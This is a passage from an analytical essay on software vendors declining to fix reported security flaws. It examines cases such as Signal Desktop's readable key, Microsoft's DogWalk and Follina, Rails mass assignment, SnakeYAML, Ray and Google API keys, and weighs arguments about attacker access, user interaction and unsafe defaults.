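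That June, in version 2.54, KeePass moved triggers into a separate settings file that applies to every user of the computer. In installed copies, it also switched off existing triggers until their owners had checked them. Changing the new file in a standard installation requires administrator rights, so a program with only the user's rights can no longer add a trigger there. The change protects the portable version less, because an attacker who can write to its folder can still replace the program.

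The KeePass project never conceded that its change fixed a vulnerability. For most installations its reasoning was sound, since an attacker who could edit the settings could usually get the passwords some other way. But the old behaviour made the theft easy and silent, and asking for the master password at least gives the owner a chance to notice.

### Signal Desktop

The desktop version of the messaging app Signal stored messages in an encrypted database and left the key in a readable file beside it. The journalist Lawrence Abrams wrote about this in 2018. A Signal support manager responded on the company's forum that "the database key was never intended to be a secret", as quoted in Slashdot's *After Criticism, Signal Agrees to Secure Plain-Text Encryption Keys*. He said that Signal Desktop had never claimed to protect stored messages and that people could encrypt their whole disk through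 the operating system.

Tsai (2024) pointed out in *Signal for Mac's "Encrypted" Database* that full-disk encryption solves a different problem. It protects the contents of a computer that is switched off, but it doesn't stop one program from reading another's files once the owner has logged in.

In April 2024 the independent developer Tom Plant submitted a fix to Signal titled *Protect database encryption key with Electron safeStorage*. It added 28 lines of code that encrypted the key using the operating system's protected storage. There was no activity on it for about three months. Then Elon Musk criticised Signal publicly, and the researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk supported his criticism, according to 9to5Mac. Mysk wrote a short script that copied Signal's folder on a Mac, then opened the copy on a virtual machine. The copy worked as a live session. New messages went either to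 the Mac or to the virtual machine, Signal gave no warning, and the phone still showed only one linked device.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, answered that the reported issues required an attacker to already have "full access to your device", which neither Signal nor any other app could fully protect against. She also objected that the researchers had gone to social media without contacting Signal, over a US holiday weekend. Mysk replied that any program the user ran could read the folder without special permissions or prompts, and that it was pointless to privately report something Signal's developers had known about since 2018. His claim that they already knew was well founded for the key, but another participant in the thread thought the session cloning was new and that Mysk should have reported it privately first.

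If the attacker already has full access, as Whittaker assumed, the readable key adds almost nothing. But the attack needs only a copy of one folder, and 9to5Mac noted that some malware can read plain files without fully controlling the machine. An attacker using such malware would gain the person's whole message history. They may also gain future messages, because removing the malware from the Mac would not by itself shut down a cloned session elsewhere.

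Signal gave way within days, when one of its developers told Plant that a test version would support the operating system's protected storage. How much this helps depends on the computer. According to Electron's *safeStorage*, the documentation for the component involved, other programs on a Mac cannot read the key unless the user allows it. On Windows, the computer's other users cannot read the key, but other programs run by the same user can. On Linux systems with no secure place to store secrets, the component uses a fixed password, which leaves the key effectively unprotected.

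On Windows, then, malware running under the user's account can still get the key, so Signal's old argument holds on that point. But a stolen copy of the folder is now normally useless on another computer. Plant had this in mind when he contrasted offline recovery of messages with "noisy live attacks like keylogging", which an attacker has to carry out on the victim's machine and which somebody may notice. Signal later encrypted attachments on disk as well, starting with version 7.18.0. In *Resource Decryption On-the-Fly in Electron*, one of its developers credits this change to community feedback.

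Whittaker's broader point has held up well. In November 2026, *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described a Reuters finding that Meta's AI assistant could read Signal messages through Android notifications and Mac permissions, without connecting to the app. Protecting the database key does not stop software from reading messages as they appear.

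Signal no longer treats an attacker's existing access as a reason not to add protections. In the same month, *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) announced that the app would restrict screen capture by the AI agents built into phone operating systems, as it had done with Microsoft's Recall on Windows the year before. An operating system has about as much access as any attacker could want, and Signal warns that the protection is incomplete (*Signal Blocks AI Agents From Reading Private Chats via Screenshots*, The Hacker News, 2026), but it evidently thinks partial protection is worth having.

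### Where the test runs out

The test compares two lists, so it cannot help when the parties disagree about what belongs on the first, which is the access the attacker starts with. In their dispute over Azure Backup for AKS, a service that backs up Kubernetes clusters, O'Leary and Microsoft disagree about which permissions the attacker needs at the start. Somebody has to reproduce the attack from a known set of permissions before the comparison is useful.

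Vague descriptions of the access an attacker starts with cause more trouble than outright disagreement. "Access to the machine" can mean a minute at an unlocked laptop, a copy of the disk made by a border officer, a program running under the owner's account, or full administrator control. Attackers with each of these kinds of access gained something different from Signal's readable key.

| Starting access | What the attacker could already do | What the readable key added |
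|---|---|---|
| A copy of the user's files, for example from an unencrypted backup | Read any file the user had not encrypted | The stored messages, and possibly a working copy of the account |
| A program running under the user's account | Read the user's files and, on many systems, record the screen or keyboard | The whole message history at once, with less risk of detection |
| Administrator control | Almost anything on the machine | Little except convenience |

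A vendor that addresses only the case in the last row can end up dismissing a real flaw. A researcher who demonstrates an attack from the first row but describes it as a danger to everyone overstates the risk.

The lists also show what an attacker can do but not how hard it is. Copying one file takes a moment and may leave no trace, whereas malware that watches the screen has to keep running and avoid the antivirus software. Both may lead to the same stolen messages, so they count as equal in a strict comparison, even though far more people could copy the file. In the KeePass and Signal disputes, the critics mostly objected to how easy the attack was, and the vendors kept answering that other attacks were possible.

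Vendors can reply that there is always one more easy attack to remove, and that each fix has drawbacks. Willy, for example, had to type his password twice. A commenter on Tsai's article worried that scandals like Signal's would push more programs to encrypt users' data with keys the users can't access, making the data harder for them to move or recover. These are sensible reasons to refuse a burdensome change that attackers could easily get around. They were weaker in Signal's case, because an outsider had already written a short fix and the people most at risk included activists and journalists' sources, who had chosen Signal for its security.

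## Refusals because the user must take part or the harm is rated too low

Vendors also discount attacks that work only if somebody opens a file or follows a link. One reason is a version of the argument about existing access. An attacker who can persuade people to open whatever he sends can send them an ordinary malicious program, so a flaw that needs the same persuasion seems to give him nothing new. Another reason is that a worm, which spreads between machines without anyone's help, can reach far more computers before defenders react than an attack that needs a click. Microsoft gives this difference as the reason its bug bar considers "extensive user interaction".

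The comparison with a malicious program fails when the user's action looks safe. Most people are somewhat wary of running a strange program, and Windows usually warns them first, but many office workers open documents from strangers as part of their job. If a flaw makes opening a document as dangerous as running a program, the attacker can also reach people who would have refused to run the program. Microsoft faced this problem twice in 2022, both times in the same Windows component.

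### DogWalk

In December 2019 the Hungarian researcher Imre Rad told Microsoft about a flaw in the Support Diagnostic Tool, which runs Windows' built-in troubleshooters. A specially made diagnostics file could make the tool save an attacker's program in the folder from which Windows starts programs when somebody signs in. The victim only had to open the file. Microsoft declined to fix the flaw, later known as DogWalk, and Rad published his findings in January 2020. Practical 365's *Microsoft Zero-Day Vulnerability Exploits Still Unpatched One Now Patched* (2022) dates the report to January, but The Stack and Sophos' *Microsoft squares away 121-CVE Patch Tuesday for August* date it to December.

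Mitja Kolsek, whose company 0patch makes unofficial fixes for Windows, quotes Microsoft's refusal at length in a post. Microsoft argued that an attacker would have to create "what amounts to a virus" and persuade somebody to download and run it. It pointed out that Outlook on the web already blocked diagnostics files. It also said that "No security boundaries are being bypassed" and that the attack did nothing the user couldn't already do.

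Kolsek (2022), in *Microsoft Diagnostic Tool "DogWalk" Package Path Traversal Gets Free Micropatches (CVE-2022-34713)*, concedes that this "does not sound unreasonable". But email was only one way to deliver the file. All the major browsers, including Microsoft's Edge, would download it as soon as somebody visited a malicious site, and a single click in the list of downloads would open it. No warning appeared, because the diagnostic tool ignored the Mark of the Web. Kolsek knew of no other file type that could run an attacker's code and that Windows would open without a warning. That undermines Microsoft's comparison with a virus, since Windows would have warned people about an ordinary one. Microsoft's argument is also hard to reconcile with the current bug bar, which does not count opening a file without a warning as extensive interaction.

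Hardly anyone paid attention to the flaw until around the start of June 2022, when a researcher called j00sean found it again. Kolsek released an unofficial patch on June 7 and did not know whether anyone had used the flaw in an attack. On August 4 Microsoft told Rad that it had reassessed his report and now considered the flaw a security issue. It released a fix on August 9, rated the flaw Important and confirmed that attackers were exploiting it.

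Rad had published the method two and a half years earlier, so Microsoft already knew most of how it worked. It had since learned that attackers were using the method, and the flaw had become much better known. Microsoft's advisory, *MSRC_CVE-2022-34713* (2022), connects the fix to the attention that Follina, another flaw in the same tool, had received: "Public discussion of a vulnerability can encourage further scrutiny on the component". A director at the security company Qualys put it more strongly in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft fixes two-year-old MSDT vulnerability in August update*, saying that Follina had "forced" Microsoft to reconsider.

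According to a press comment in CXOToday (2022), Microsoft also said the flaw qualified for a patch after a revision to the bug bar. Outsiders can't check this because the revision history in the current bug bar starts in March 2025. If Microsoft did change the rule, it would be useful to know whether it did so before or after it learned of the attacks.

On the first day, Microsoft's advisory described the fixed flaw as a "variant" of DogWalk, wording preserved in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft August 2022 Patch Tuesday* (2022). Rad told The Stack that either the wording was bad or somebody had improved on his finding. Microsoft updated the advisory the next day, and it now describes the fix as one for DogWalk itself, so attackers had apparently been using the flaw that Microsoft had declined to fix.

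### Follina

The Follina refusal is harder to defend, because the researcher who reported the flaw had already seen it used in an attack. A malicious Word document could fetch a web page that made the diagnostic tool run the attacker's commands. This worked even with macros, the small programs inside documents that attackers usually rely on, switched off. A member of the Shadow Chaser Group, a team that hunts for sophisticated hacking groups, reported the flaw to Microsoft on April 12, 2022. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Confirms Exploitation of ‘Follina’ Zero-Day Vulnerability*, he told the company that a sample was already in circulation, and Microsoft classed the report as "not a security related issue".

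Microsoft's reason for refusing, according to BetaNews' *Why has Microsoft still not fixed a weeks-old, actively exploited vulnerability* (2022), was that the diagnostic tool requires a password. The attack evidently worked without one. Microsoft seems to have been wrong about how the tool behaved, and an engineer who had followed the sample to the end would probably have noticed.

Microsoft had also been warned earlier. According to a timeline by Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who named Follina, other researchers showed Microsoft the same technique in March 2021 using its Teams app (Krebs on Security, 2022). Microsoft fixed Teams without announcing it but did not fix Office or the diagnostic tool. An undergraduate thesis had described the technique in August 2020.

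On May 27, 2022, a different researcher posted publicly about a malicious document that used the flaw. According to Microsoft (2022), the company issued a CVE record and a workaround on May 30, released a patch on June 14 and added a further protection on July 12. It thanked the researcher whose report it had refused in April, but its guidance did not explain the refusal.

Microsoft had been told of an attack in April, so evidence of one plainly wasn't enough by itself. The difference in late May was publicity, which also led many more people to examine the flaw. Within days, researchers confirmed that the attack worked against several versions of Office, which ruled out the argument about the password. The embarrassment and the better analysis came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, but Microsoft released a patch eighteen days after the public post.

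Follina also shows how poorly the amount of user interaction predicts what attackers will do. Microsoft noted that Office normally opens documents from the internet in Protected View, a restricted mode that blocked the attack. Many victims therefore had to do more than open a file, whereas DogWalk needed one click and gave no warning. Yet as far as anybody knows, attackers ignored DogWalk for a long time, while a Chinese group used Follina against local government staff in the United States and Europe and a large Australian telecommunications company, according to the Qualys director. Attackers know that people who work with documents are used to dismissing Protected View.

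### Shortcut files

Microsoft refused a report about Windows shortcut files in September 2024, the date given in BornCity's *Windows shortcut exploit used by state hackers as a 0-day since 2017*. Double-clicking a shortcut starts a program or opens a document. The shortcut contains a command, which Windows displays in the file's properties. Attackers had been putting a long run of blank characters before the malicious part of the command, so a person who checked the properties before opening the file saw nothing suspicious.

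Trend Micro, the security company that runs the Zero Day Initiative, found nearly a thousand such files and linked the technique to 11 state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. The attacks went back to 2017 and mostly aimed at espionage and data theft. CyberInsider reported that the Zero Day Initiative, which tracked the flaw as ZDI-CAN-25373, sent Microsoft a working demonstration, but Microsoft rated the severity low. The later CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-9491*, scores the flaw 7.0, which counts as High.

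Microsoft explained itself more fully here than over Follina. It told SecurityWeek that people don't usually inspect a file's properties and that Microsoft Defender, its antivirus software, could recognise the technique. The flaw did not meet the bar for immediate servicing, but Microsoft was considering a change in a future feature release. In guidance from around November 1, 2025, it added that Windows already identifies shortcuts as potentially dangerous and "strongly" recommended heeding the warning, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues Unannounced Patch for Zero-Day LNK Vulnerability Used in Real-World Attacks*.

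By then Microsoft had started to change the display. According to the CVE record, Windows 11 25H2 shows the full command, and the October 2025 updates brought the same change to the previous version and to Windows Server 2025. Microsoft did not announce the change. 0patch's *Microsoft Silently Patched CVE-2025-9491* (2025) reports that Kolsek's company noticed it while preparing its own fix and found no matching entry among the 63 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's November notes. Kolsek later said the change had been rolling out gradually since June.

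According to BeyondMachines, hackers used the technique against diplomats in several European countries in September and October 2025. If the rollout of the fix began in June, this second wave of attacks cannot have prompted it. There was no new technical fact either. Trend Micro had analysed the earlier campaigns before it submitted its demonstration, although it isn't clear how much of that analysis Microsoft received. The clearest change between the refusal and the fix is that Trend Micro published its findings in March 2025. But the fix also fits what Microsoft had told reporters, and Microsoft's servicing criteria allow it to consider a declined flaw for the next version of Windows. Of the Microsoft cases here, this one looks least like a reversal.

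Microsoft's argument about the harm is also better than the headlines suggested. If victims rarely look at a shortcut's properties, most of these attacks would have worked without the blank characters. A thousand malicious files show that attackers like shortcuts and that many of them thought hiding the command was worthwhile, but nobody knows how many extra victims it produced. But the few people who do check are the ones who might have raised the alarm, and Windows was misleading them. The repair helps them only a little because, as 0patch pointed out, Windows now puts a command of up to about 32,000 characters in a single-line box, so a careful person has to scroll through it or copy it elsewhere.

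### When the rating ends the case

Microsoft initially put off fixing BadSuccessor, a flaw that the security company Akamai reported in 2025, solely because of its severity rating. The flaw involved a new type of account in Windows Server 2025. Someone with fairly limited permissions in a company's directory, the system that controls accounts across a Windows network, could use this account type to gain the powers of any user, including administrators. Microsoft confirmed the finding, rated it Moderate and said it would fix the flaw at some later time. Akamai published its findings in May, before there was a patch, and Microsoft released one in August. Microsoft already had the technical details, so if it hurried, publicity was the most likely reason, though it had never ruled out a fix.

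Microsoft's reasoning is easier to follow in a 2026 dispute, because the researcher quoted the company's emails. The flaw involved NTLM, an old protocol that Windows uses to sign in to other computers. If a person clicked a certain kind of link, Windows would try to sign in to the attacker's server and send it a value derived from the person's password. An attacker may be able to work out the password from that value, or forward the sign-in attempt to another machine and get in as the victim. On April 14, Microsoft patched a flaw with the same effect in its screenshot program, the Snipping Tool. The next day, the researcher reported the new one, which was in Windows search.

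According to the timeline in Huntress' *When "Moderate" Means "Sometimes"*, Microsoft closed the report within a day as social engineering, which requires user interaction. The researcher objected, citing similar flaws that had received CVE records, and Microsoft reopened the case on April 21. On May 15 it closed the case again, this time because the severity was Moderate.

When asked why it had fixed the Snipping Tool flaw, Microsoft replied, "Typically, only Important and Critical severity cases meet our bar for servicing". The published criteria don't state this cut-off. But Microsoft confirmed that the Snipping Tool flaw was also rated Moderate, and said only that "different factors" sometimes lead to exceptions. One possible factor is the risk of the repair. Huntress notes that a fix for the search flaw would have to change code that Windows Explorer shares between two kinds of link,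 which may be riskier than changing a screenshot program. If that was the reason, Microsoft could have told the researcher, who could then have disputed it.

Microsoft's bug bar connects the two arguments by rating some flaws lower when a user must take part. In June 2025 Microsoft added entries for attacks that make a computer sign in to an attacker's machine. Such a flaw is Important if an anonymous attacker can exploit it without any user interaction, but Moderate if somebody has to click. Microsoft's general rule that following a link is not "extensive" interaction doesn't prevent the lower rating, because any interaction is enough under this entry. The rule that keeps privilege escalations from falling below Important doesn't apply either, because Microsoft classifies these attacks as spoofing.

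Requiring a click matters much less on the ten-point CVSS scale than on Microsoft's, where it determines whether customers can normally expect an update. The search flaw scores 4.3 by the researcher's calculation, and would score 5.3 under the CVSS formula if the victim didn't have to do anything. DogWalk would have scored 8.4 instead of 7.8. The search flaw scores low mainly because the direct loss is a small piece of information, and the score does not include what an attacker might do with it afterwards.

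A Moderate rating is still defensible, because the leaked value is not the password and how much it helps an attacker depends on how the company has set up its network. Companies can also stop the whole class of attack by blocking outgoing file-sharing connections from machines that don't need them, but they may not know they should. A company that relies on CVE records to decide what needs attention would have patched the Snipping Tool without learning about the problem in Windows search.

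Microsoft does not seem inclined to change its threshold. According to a news article reposted on longform.social, Tom Gallagher, who leads engineering at MSRC, wrote in 2026 that "we are not changing our bug bar", but said the company would keep evaluating it.

### Are the refusals right on average?

Microsoft's defenders can fairly reply that a few famous cases prove little, because reporters write about the declined flaw that is later used in an espionage campaign and not about the hundreds that never hurt anyone. If most reports of this kind describe flaws that never cause harm, declining them could be a sound policy even though it sometimes has serious consequences.

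Childs (2022), in *The August 2022 Security Update Review*, counted 121 new Microsoft fixes that month. Attackers were known to be using only one of the flaws when the patches came out. Sophos counted another 20 that Microsoft considered "more likely" to be exploited. By this rough base rate, attacks are rare even among the flaws Microsoft agrees to fix, and they may well be rarer among those it declines to fix.

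However, the same figures also weaken the argument. In August 2022 Microsoft fixed roughly a hundred flaws that it did not particularly expect anyone to exploit, so it doesn't regard a low chance of attack as a sufficient reason to leave a flaw alone. It also considers how bad an attack would be. Suppose that one declined flaw in a hundred leads to attacks. Declining all hundred is still a mistake if those attacks do more damage than it would have cost to repair every flaw, including the cost of any software the repairs broke. The one flaw under attack that month was DogWalk, which Microsoft had declined. This counts against the argument, although a single month can't establish a rate.

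The average rate of attacks is also a poor guide when the vendor knows more about the particular case. In 2019 it was reasonable to guess that nobody would bother to exploit DogWalk, and the guess held for a long time. The Follina report, however, described an attack that had already happened. A vendor that relies on the low average rate should reopen the question as soon as it has evidence of an attack, whatever its engineers think of the flaw.

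To test the argument properly, researchers would need every report that Microsoft declined over a year or more, with the reason and severity rating, and would have to track each flaw for several years to see whether attackers used it. They could compare these flaws with accepted ones of the same type, but only for the period before each patch, because a patch both protects customers and shows attackers where to look. They would also need to estimate the damage from each attack and the cost of each repair, because the attack rate alone would not show whether declining was the better choice.

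Outsiders can't compile a full record of attacks that use declined flaws. Microsoft told the researcher in the Windows search case that it does not typically publish CVE records for flaws rated below Important. Responding to criticism of its cloud service in The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*, it said that it assigns CVEs only when customers have to act. Public lists of exploited flaws, including CISA's, use CVE identifiers, so an attack that uses a declined flaw may never appear in them. Security companies are also less likely to look for attacks on a flaw without an identifier, which would make declined flaws seem safer than they are.

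Microsoft has the reports it declined, and its Defender software runs on a very large number of computers and detects at least some of the techniques the company has declined to patch. Each year, Microsoft could publish how many reports it declined, how many of those it later reopened and how many involved flaws it saw used in attacks, without describing any unpatched flaw.

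## Refusals because the feature is meant to do this

Like Google with Config Connector, other vendors have defended powerful features by saying that customers are responsible for using them safely. The researcher often accepts that the feature is useful but objects to its default setting. The dispute is then over whether the customers who need protection or those who need the power should have to change the default.

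### Ruby on Rails

Ruby on Rails is a framework of ready-made code for building websites. Its "mass assignment" feature lets a developer copy everything a visitor submits in a form into a database record with a single line of code. In early 2012 Rails accepted any field by default, even one the form didn't contain, so a visitor could add a field and change, for example, the record's creation date. Developers could list the fields visitors were allowed to change, or the ones they weren't, but Rails required neither.

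The project had known about the danger for years. *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate* (Willis, 2012) reports that a 2008 article found four of the five most popular Rails applications vulnerable. In July 2011 the Rails developer Michael Koziarski sent the project's security mailing list a notice that began "This is not a code vulnerability but a best practice advisory". He wrote that almost every application should list its permitted fields for almost every type of record. This protection was off by default, though he said a later release might change that.

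On March 1, 2012, developer Egor Homakov opened an issue in the Rails project's public tracker, asking how Rails could force people to protect their sites from a security weakness. One Rails developer accused him of trolling. The next day Homakov used the weakness on GitHub, which hosts the Rails code and is itself a Rails site, to file an issue dated in the year 3012. Xavier Noria of the Rails team then closed the original issue, saying "the pros of the default configuration outweigh the pros of the alternative". When Homakov argued that his use of it on GitHub proved how common the problem was, Noria replied that the team already knew about it and that "it is your responsibility to secure your application".

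On March 4 Homakov attached his own key, a credential for uploading code, to the Rails project's GitHub account and added a harmless file to its code. GitHub suspended him and repaired the faulty form in about an hour, according to its *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation*. The company reinstated him after finding no malicious intent. It explained in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) that it had suspended him because he exploited this flaw without reporting it first.

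Koziarski changed the Rails code almost immediately. The next release, announced on March 30 by spastorino (2012), in *[ANN] Rails 3.2.3 has been released!*, made the list of permitted fields compulsory by default in new applications. The project also designed a more thorough replacement, which dhh (2012), in *Strong parameters*, described as an established practice "with some vinegar mixed in for when you forget". From Rails 4.0, mass assignment failed with an error until the developer listed the permitted fields. Ruby on Rails' later documentation, *Strong Parameters*, has the same rule.

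As Noria said, the Rails team already knew about the mechanism, but Homakov had shown that GitHub had failed to guard against it. Noria's position depended on competent developers protecting their own applications, and the commenter Eric Mill pointed out that GitHub had been built by "some of the most experienced Rails developers in the world". Embarrassment at finding a stranger's file in its own code probably also helped change the team's mind.

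### SnakeYAML

The maintainer of SnakeYAML defended a more dangerous default. SnakeYAML is a library that lets Java programs read YAML, a text format often used for settings. A YAML file can name a type of object for the program to create, and before version 2.0 the library by default created almost any type the file named. Creating some types of object triggers other actions, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code in the program that read it. The library also had a safe mode, SafeConstructor, which restricted the types, but developers had to turn it on.

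GreyNoise Labs (2024) collected the maintainer's replies to complaints. He wrote that the code execution "is intentional - this is why people use YAML", and that anyone reading a file from an untrusted source should clean it first. He blamed the complaints on "low quality tooling", meaning the security scanners that flagged his library.

Many people use YAML only because it is easy to read, and don't know that a settings file can create arbitrary objects. Cleaning a file before the library reads it is also awkward, because a developer would need something like a second YAML reader to find the dangerous parts. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting org.yaml:snakeyaml package* (2022) records a better argument from the maintainers, that the attack works only if the application already trusts the file or an attacker has already broken that trust. This is the argument about existing access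 again, and it holds for a settings file that only an administrator can write, but not for a web service that accepts YAML from strangers.

According to Bowes, a researcher at GreyNoise, the default had led to at least eight vulnerabilities before it received its own CVE record, CVE-2022-1471. Google's security researchers had reported the default itself, and they recommend the safe mode for untrusted files in their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-mjmj-j48q-9wg2* (2022). MITRE's official record, *CVE-2022-1471*, links to notices from companies whose products include the library and to a published attack on PyTorch's server for running machine learning models.

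Version 2.0 made the safe mode the default in early 2023. Leitschuh (2025), an open-source security researcher, recalled a "Won't Fix" record, a thread of 160 comments and "a phone call from the beach" before the maintainer agreed. The scanners may have mattered as much as the arguments. During the dispute, the maintainer had asked for a solution that "makes this low quality tooling to shut up", and the obvious solution was to change the default.

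### Smart Install and Ray

Smart Install, from the network equipment maker Cisco, and Ray, a framework for spreading AI workloads across many machines, both accept powerful commands without a login. Their makers assumed that only trusted people could reach them.

Smart Install lets a company set up a new switch, the device that connects computers on a network, without sending an engineer to configure it. A blank switch can reasonably accept instructions without a password, since nobody has set one yet, but the feature stayed on after setup. In February 2017, in a notice about "protocol misuse", Cisco (2017) warned that people were scanning the internet for switches with the feature on. Without logging in, an attacker could change a switch's settings, restart it, load different system software and run privileged commands.

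Cisco did not consider the misuse of Smart Install a vulnerability in its software or in the feature, because the switch was executing commands as designed. CERT-EU, the computer security team for the EU's institutions, reported Cisco's position in *CISCO Smart Install Protocol Issues* (2017) but called the misuse "a potentially serious threat" because many modern switches and routers had the feature on by default.

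Dark Reading's *Cisco Warns of Possible Smart Install Client Hacking* attributes the design to an older threat model, meaning the set of attackers a product is meant to resist. When Cisco released Smart Install, few people worried about somebody hacking the switch. Cisco had since introduced a newer setup system, but some customers who used it left Smart Install listening for connections, which exposed them to attacks through a feature they had never used.

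By April 2018, attackers had misused Smart Install in several countries, sometimes against critical infrastructure, and Cisco believed some of them worked for governments. Cyberint's *Security Bulletin* reported that vandals had left political messages on switches, and that a search had found more than 168,000 devices exposing the protocol to the internet. It also reported that scanning had doubled after Cisco issued a warning that February. The warning may not have caused the increase, but a vendor that publicises a danger and leaves customers to remove it also informs attackers.

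CVE-2018-0171 is a separate problem in Smart Install, a coding error in how the feature handles malformed messages. Cisco accepted it as a vulnerability and patched it in March 2018, but the patch doesn't prevent misuse of the commands that Smart Install is supposed to accept. The count of 168,000 exposed devices doesn't distinguish between the two problems, so it doesn't measure how many lacked the patch.

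Cisco gave customers instructions for protecting their switches and a free tool for finding switches that still had the feature on. These helped companies that read security notices. But switches tend to stay in use for years, and the companies least likely to have turned the feature off were probably also the least likely to run the tool.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, took a similar position in 2023. Ray is designed to run the code people send it, and it did so for anyone who could connect. According to a summary by Plushcap, Anyscale fixed four of five reported flaws but declined to fix the fifth, the missing login, which became CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale called this a design decision, saying that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster of machines Ray controls. It saw some value in a login as an extra layer of defence, and planned to add one.

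Leaving a login out of Ray is a coherent design. If a company's network admits only people who are allowed to run code on the cluster, the missing login gives them no extra access. Anyscale had also said in its documentation that Ray was not for use outside a strictly controlled network, so anyone who put a cluster on the open internet was ignoring an explicit instruction.

Many people ignored it or never read it. Attackers took over exposed clusters in a campaign that researchers named ShadowRay. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* reports that a later campaign turned them into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and puts the number of exposed Ray servers at over 230,000. In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca suggested that if Ray was going to have no login, it could at least block connections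 from outside the immediate network by default. The software would then have enforced the boundary Anyscale wanted.

Ray had no login until version 2.52.0, released by December 2025. The login requires programs to send a secret token with each request, but SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-48022* describes it as optional, and it is off unless the customer turns it on. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE identifiers, treated this new default as a separate vulnerability but had to withdraw its record that December. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the record was withdrawn because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the 2023 record.

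The 2023 record remains, and MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* has included a note about the optional token since December 2025. In October 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked it as disputed, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Its description lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although Ray had no token login until 2.52.0. A customer who checks only the version numbers could run a later release with no login and believe the problem was fixed.

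### Google's API keys

Google's dispute with the security company Truffle Security began with a default that had once been reasonable. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. Google's keys mainly identified the project to bill, and for more than a decade Google told developers the keys were not secret. In its Google Maps instructions, it told them to paste the key into a web page's public code.

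Google then let the same keys work with Gemini, its family of AI models. When someone enabled Gemini for a cloud project, any unrestricted key in that project could use it, including keys that had been on public web pages for years. Google gave no warning of the change. A stranger who copied such a key could read files the key's owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on the owner's account.

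Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked credentials, searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this access. It reported them to Google on November 21. According to Leon's timeline in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Google answered four days later that the behaviour was intended. Truffle Security then sent examples from Google's own websites, one of which had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. On December 2 Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and raised its severity. In January it classed the problem as a privilege escalation, and Truffle Security published its findings in February 2026.

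Leon argues that the order of events makes this a privilege escalation and not a customer's misconfiguration. The developer published a harmless key, and Google later made it powerful. This also exposes a gap in the before-and-after test, because a stranger reading the web page had a copy of the key throughout, and Google changed what the key could do.

Google had a partial defence. Developers could restrict each key to particular services, and the console where they created keys displayed a warning about unauthorised use of unrestricted ones. Somebody at the customer's company also had to enable Gemini, but that person might not have known that a colleague had put a Maps key on the website three years earlier. As Willison (2026) observed, it was "very easy to accidentally enable Gemini billing" on a key that was already public. Google could not say that these customers had ignored its advice,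 as it could in the Config Connector dispute, because they had followed it.

The number of keys at risk was probably much larger than Truffle Security's count, because developers also put keys in phone apps. PPC Land reports that the security company Quokka found over 35,000 unique Google keys in a scan of 250,000 apps, although not all of them necessarily worked with Gemini. Developers told Truffle Security about large bills, including one for $10,000 at a small Canadian business and one that supposedly reached a million dollars. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) repeats these accounts, along with a Reddit post about $82,000 in charges over 48 hours. The Reddit case involved a stolen Gemini key that may never have been a Maps key, so it is better evidence of how much a leaked key can cost than of the losses this default caused.

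### Who should have to change the setting?

Vendors are right that safety sometimes depends on facts only the customer knows. SnakeYAML's maintainer cannot tell whether a file comes from the program's owner or from a stranger, and Anyscale cannot see who can reach a cluster. The protections vendors point to also work. Mill, who thought the Rails default was a mistake, conceded that GitHub had secured itself within minutes without any change to Rails.

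A protection doesn't help, though, if customers don't realise they need it. When the default is safe, a developer who needs the powerful version usually finds out as soon as something fails, and spends an hour or so looking up how to turn it on. An unsafe default causes no visible problem until somebody attacks, and the attack may compromise the whole system.

Expertise helps less than vendors tend to assume. GitHub's engineers missed the Rails setting, and Google's own teams left public keys that gave access to Gemini. Experts may even be poor judges of a default, because they know the workaround and use it without thinking. Willis quotes a reader's comment that if a programming language feature makes secure code hard to write, "it is hard for experts in that language to see why it's a problem".

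A safe default inconveniences only a minority when few customers need the disputed capability. Koziarski himself said that very few Rails applications could safely do without a list of permitted fields. Hardly anyone needs Smart Install once a switch is running, or wants a Maps key to work with Gemini. Ray is a harder case, because every customer needs it to run code, and a compulsory login would add a step even for somebody experimenting on a laptop. Anyscale could still have required a login only for connections from other machines.

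A safe default doesn't fully solve the problem either. If it gets in the way too often, developers will copy a line from a forum that switches it off, and may not understand what protection they have given up. But they have at least made a choice, and anyone reviewing the code can notice that line much more easily than a missing safety setting.

### What a safer default breaks

The usual remedy is to keep the feature and change the default. Rails still has mass assignment, and SnakeYAML can still create arbitrary objects if a developer opts in. According to DoiT, Google Maps and Firebase, Google's service for app developers, also keep their ordinary keys. Few of the critics had wanted the features removed, but the vendors still resisted for a long time, mainly because other people's software comes to depend on a default and some of it stops working when the default changes.

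PHP, a language for building websites, had faced this problem before Rails did. Its register_globals setting, which was on by default, let visitors set variables inside a program. Defenders said that existing applications relied on the setting and that anyone worried could turn it off. PHP eventually gave in to public concern and removed it, but by then, according to Willis, developers had ridiculed it for years.

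Rails avoided most of the breakage in version 3.2.3 by changing the default only for newly generated applications. The announcement warned of little more than outdated tutorials. But existing applications stayed as exposed as before, just after Homakov had made the weakness famous. When a blogger posted an analysis of the affair on another Rails site, comments with forged dates soon appeared beneath it, two of them apparently from someone other than Homakov. Rails 4.0 applied the stricter rule more widely, so developers had to rewrite older code or install an add-on that kept the old method working. According to FreeBSD's description of the add-on, the Rails project would support it only until version 5.0.

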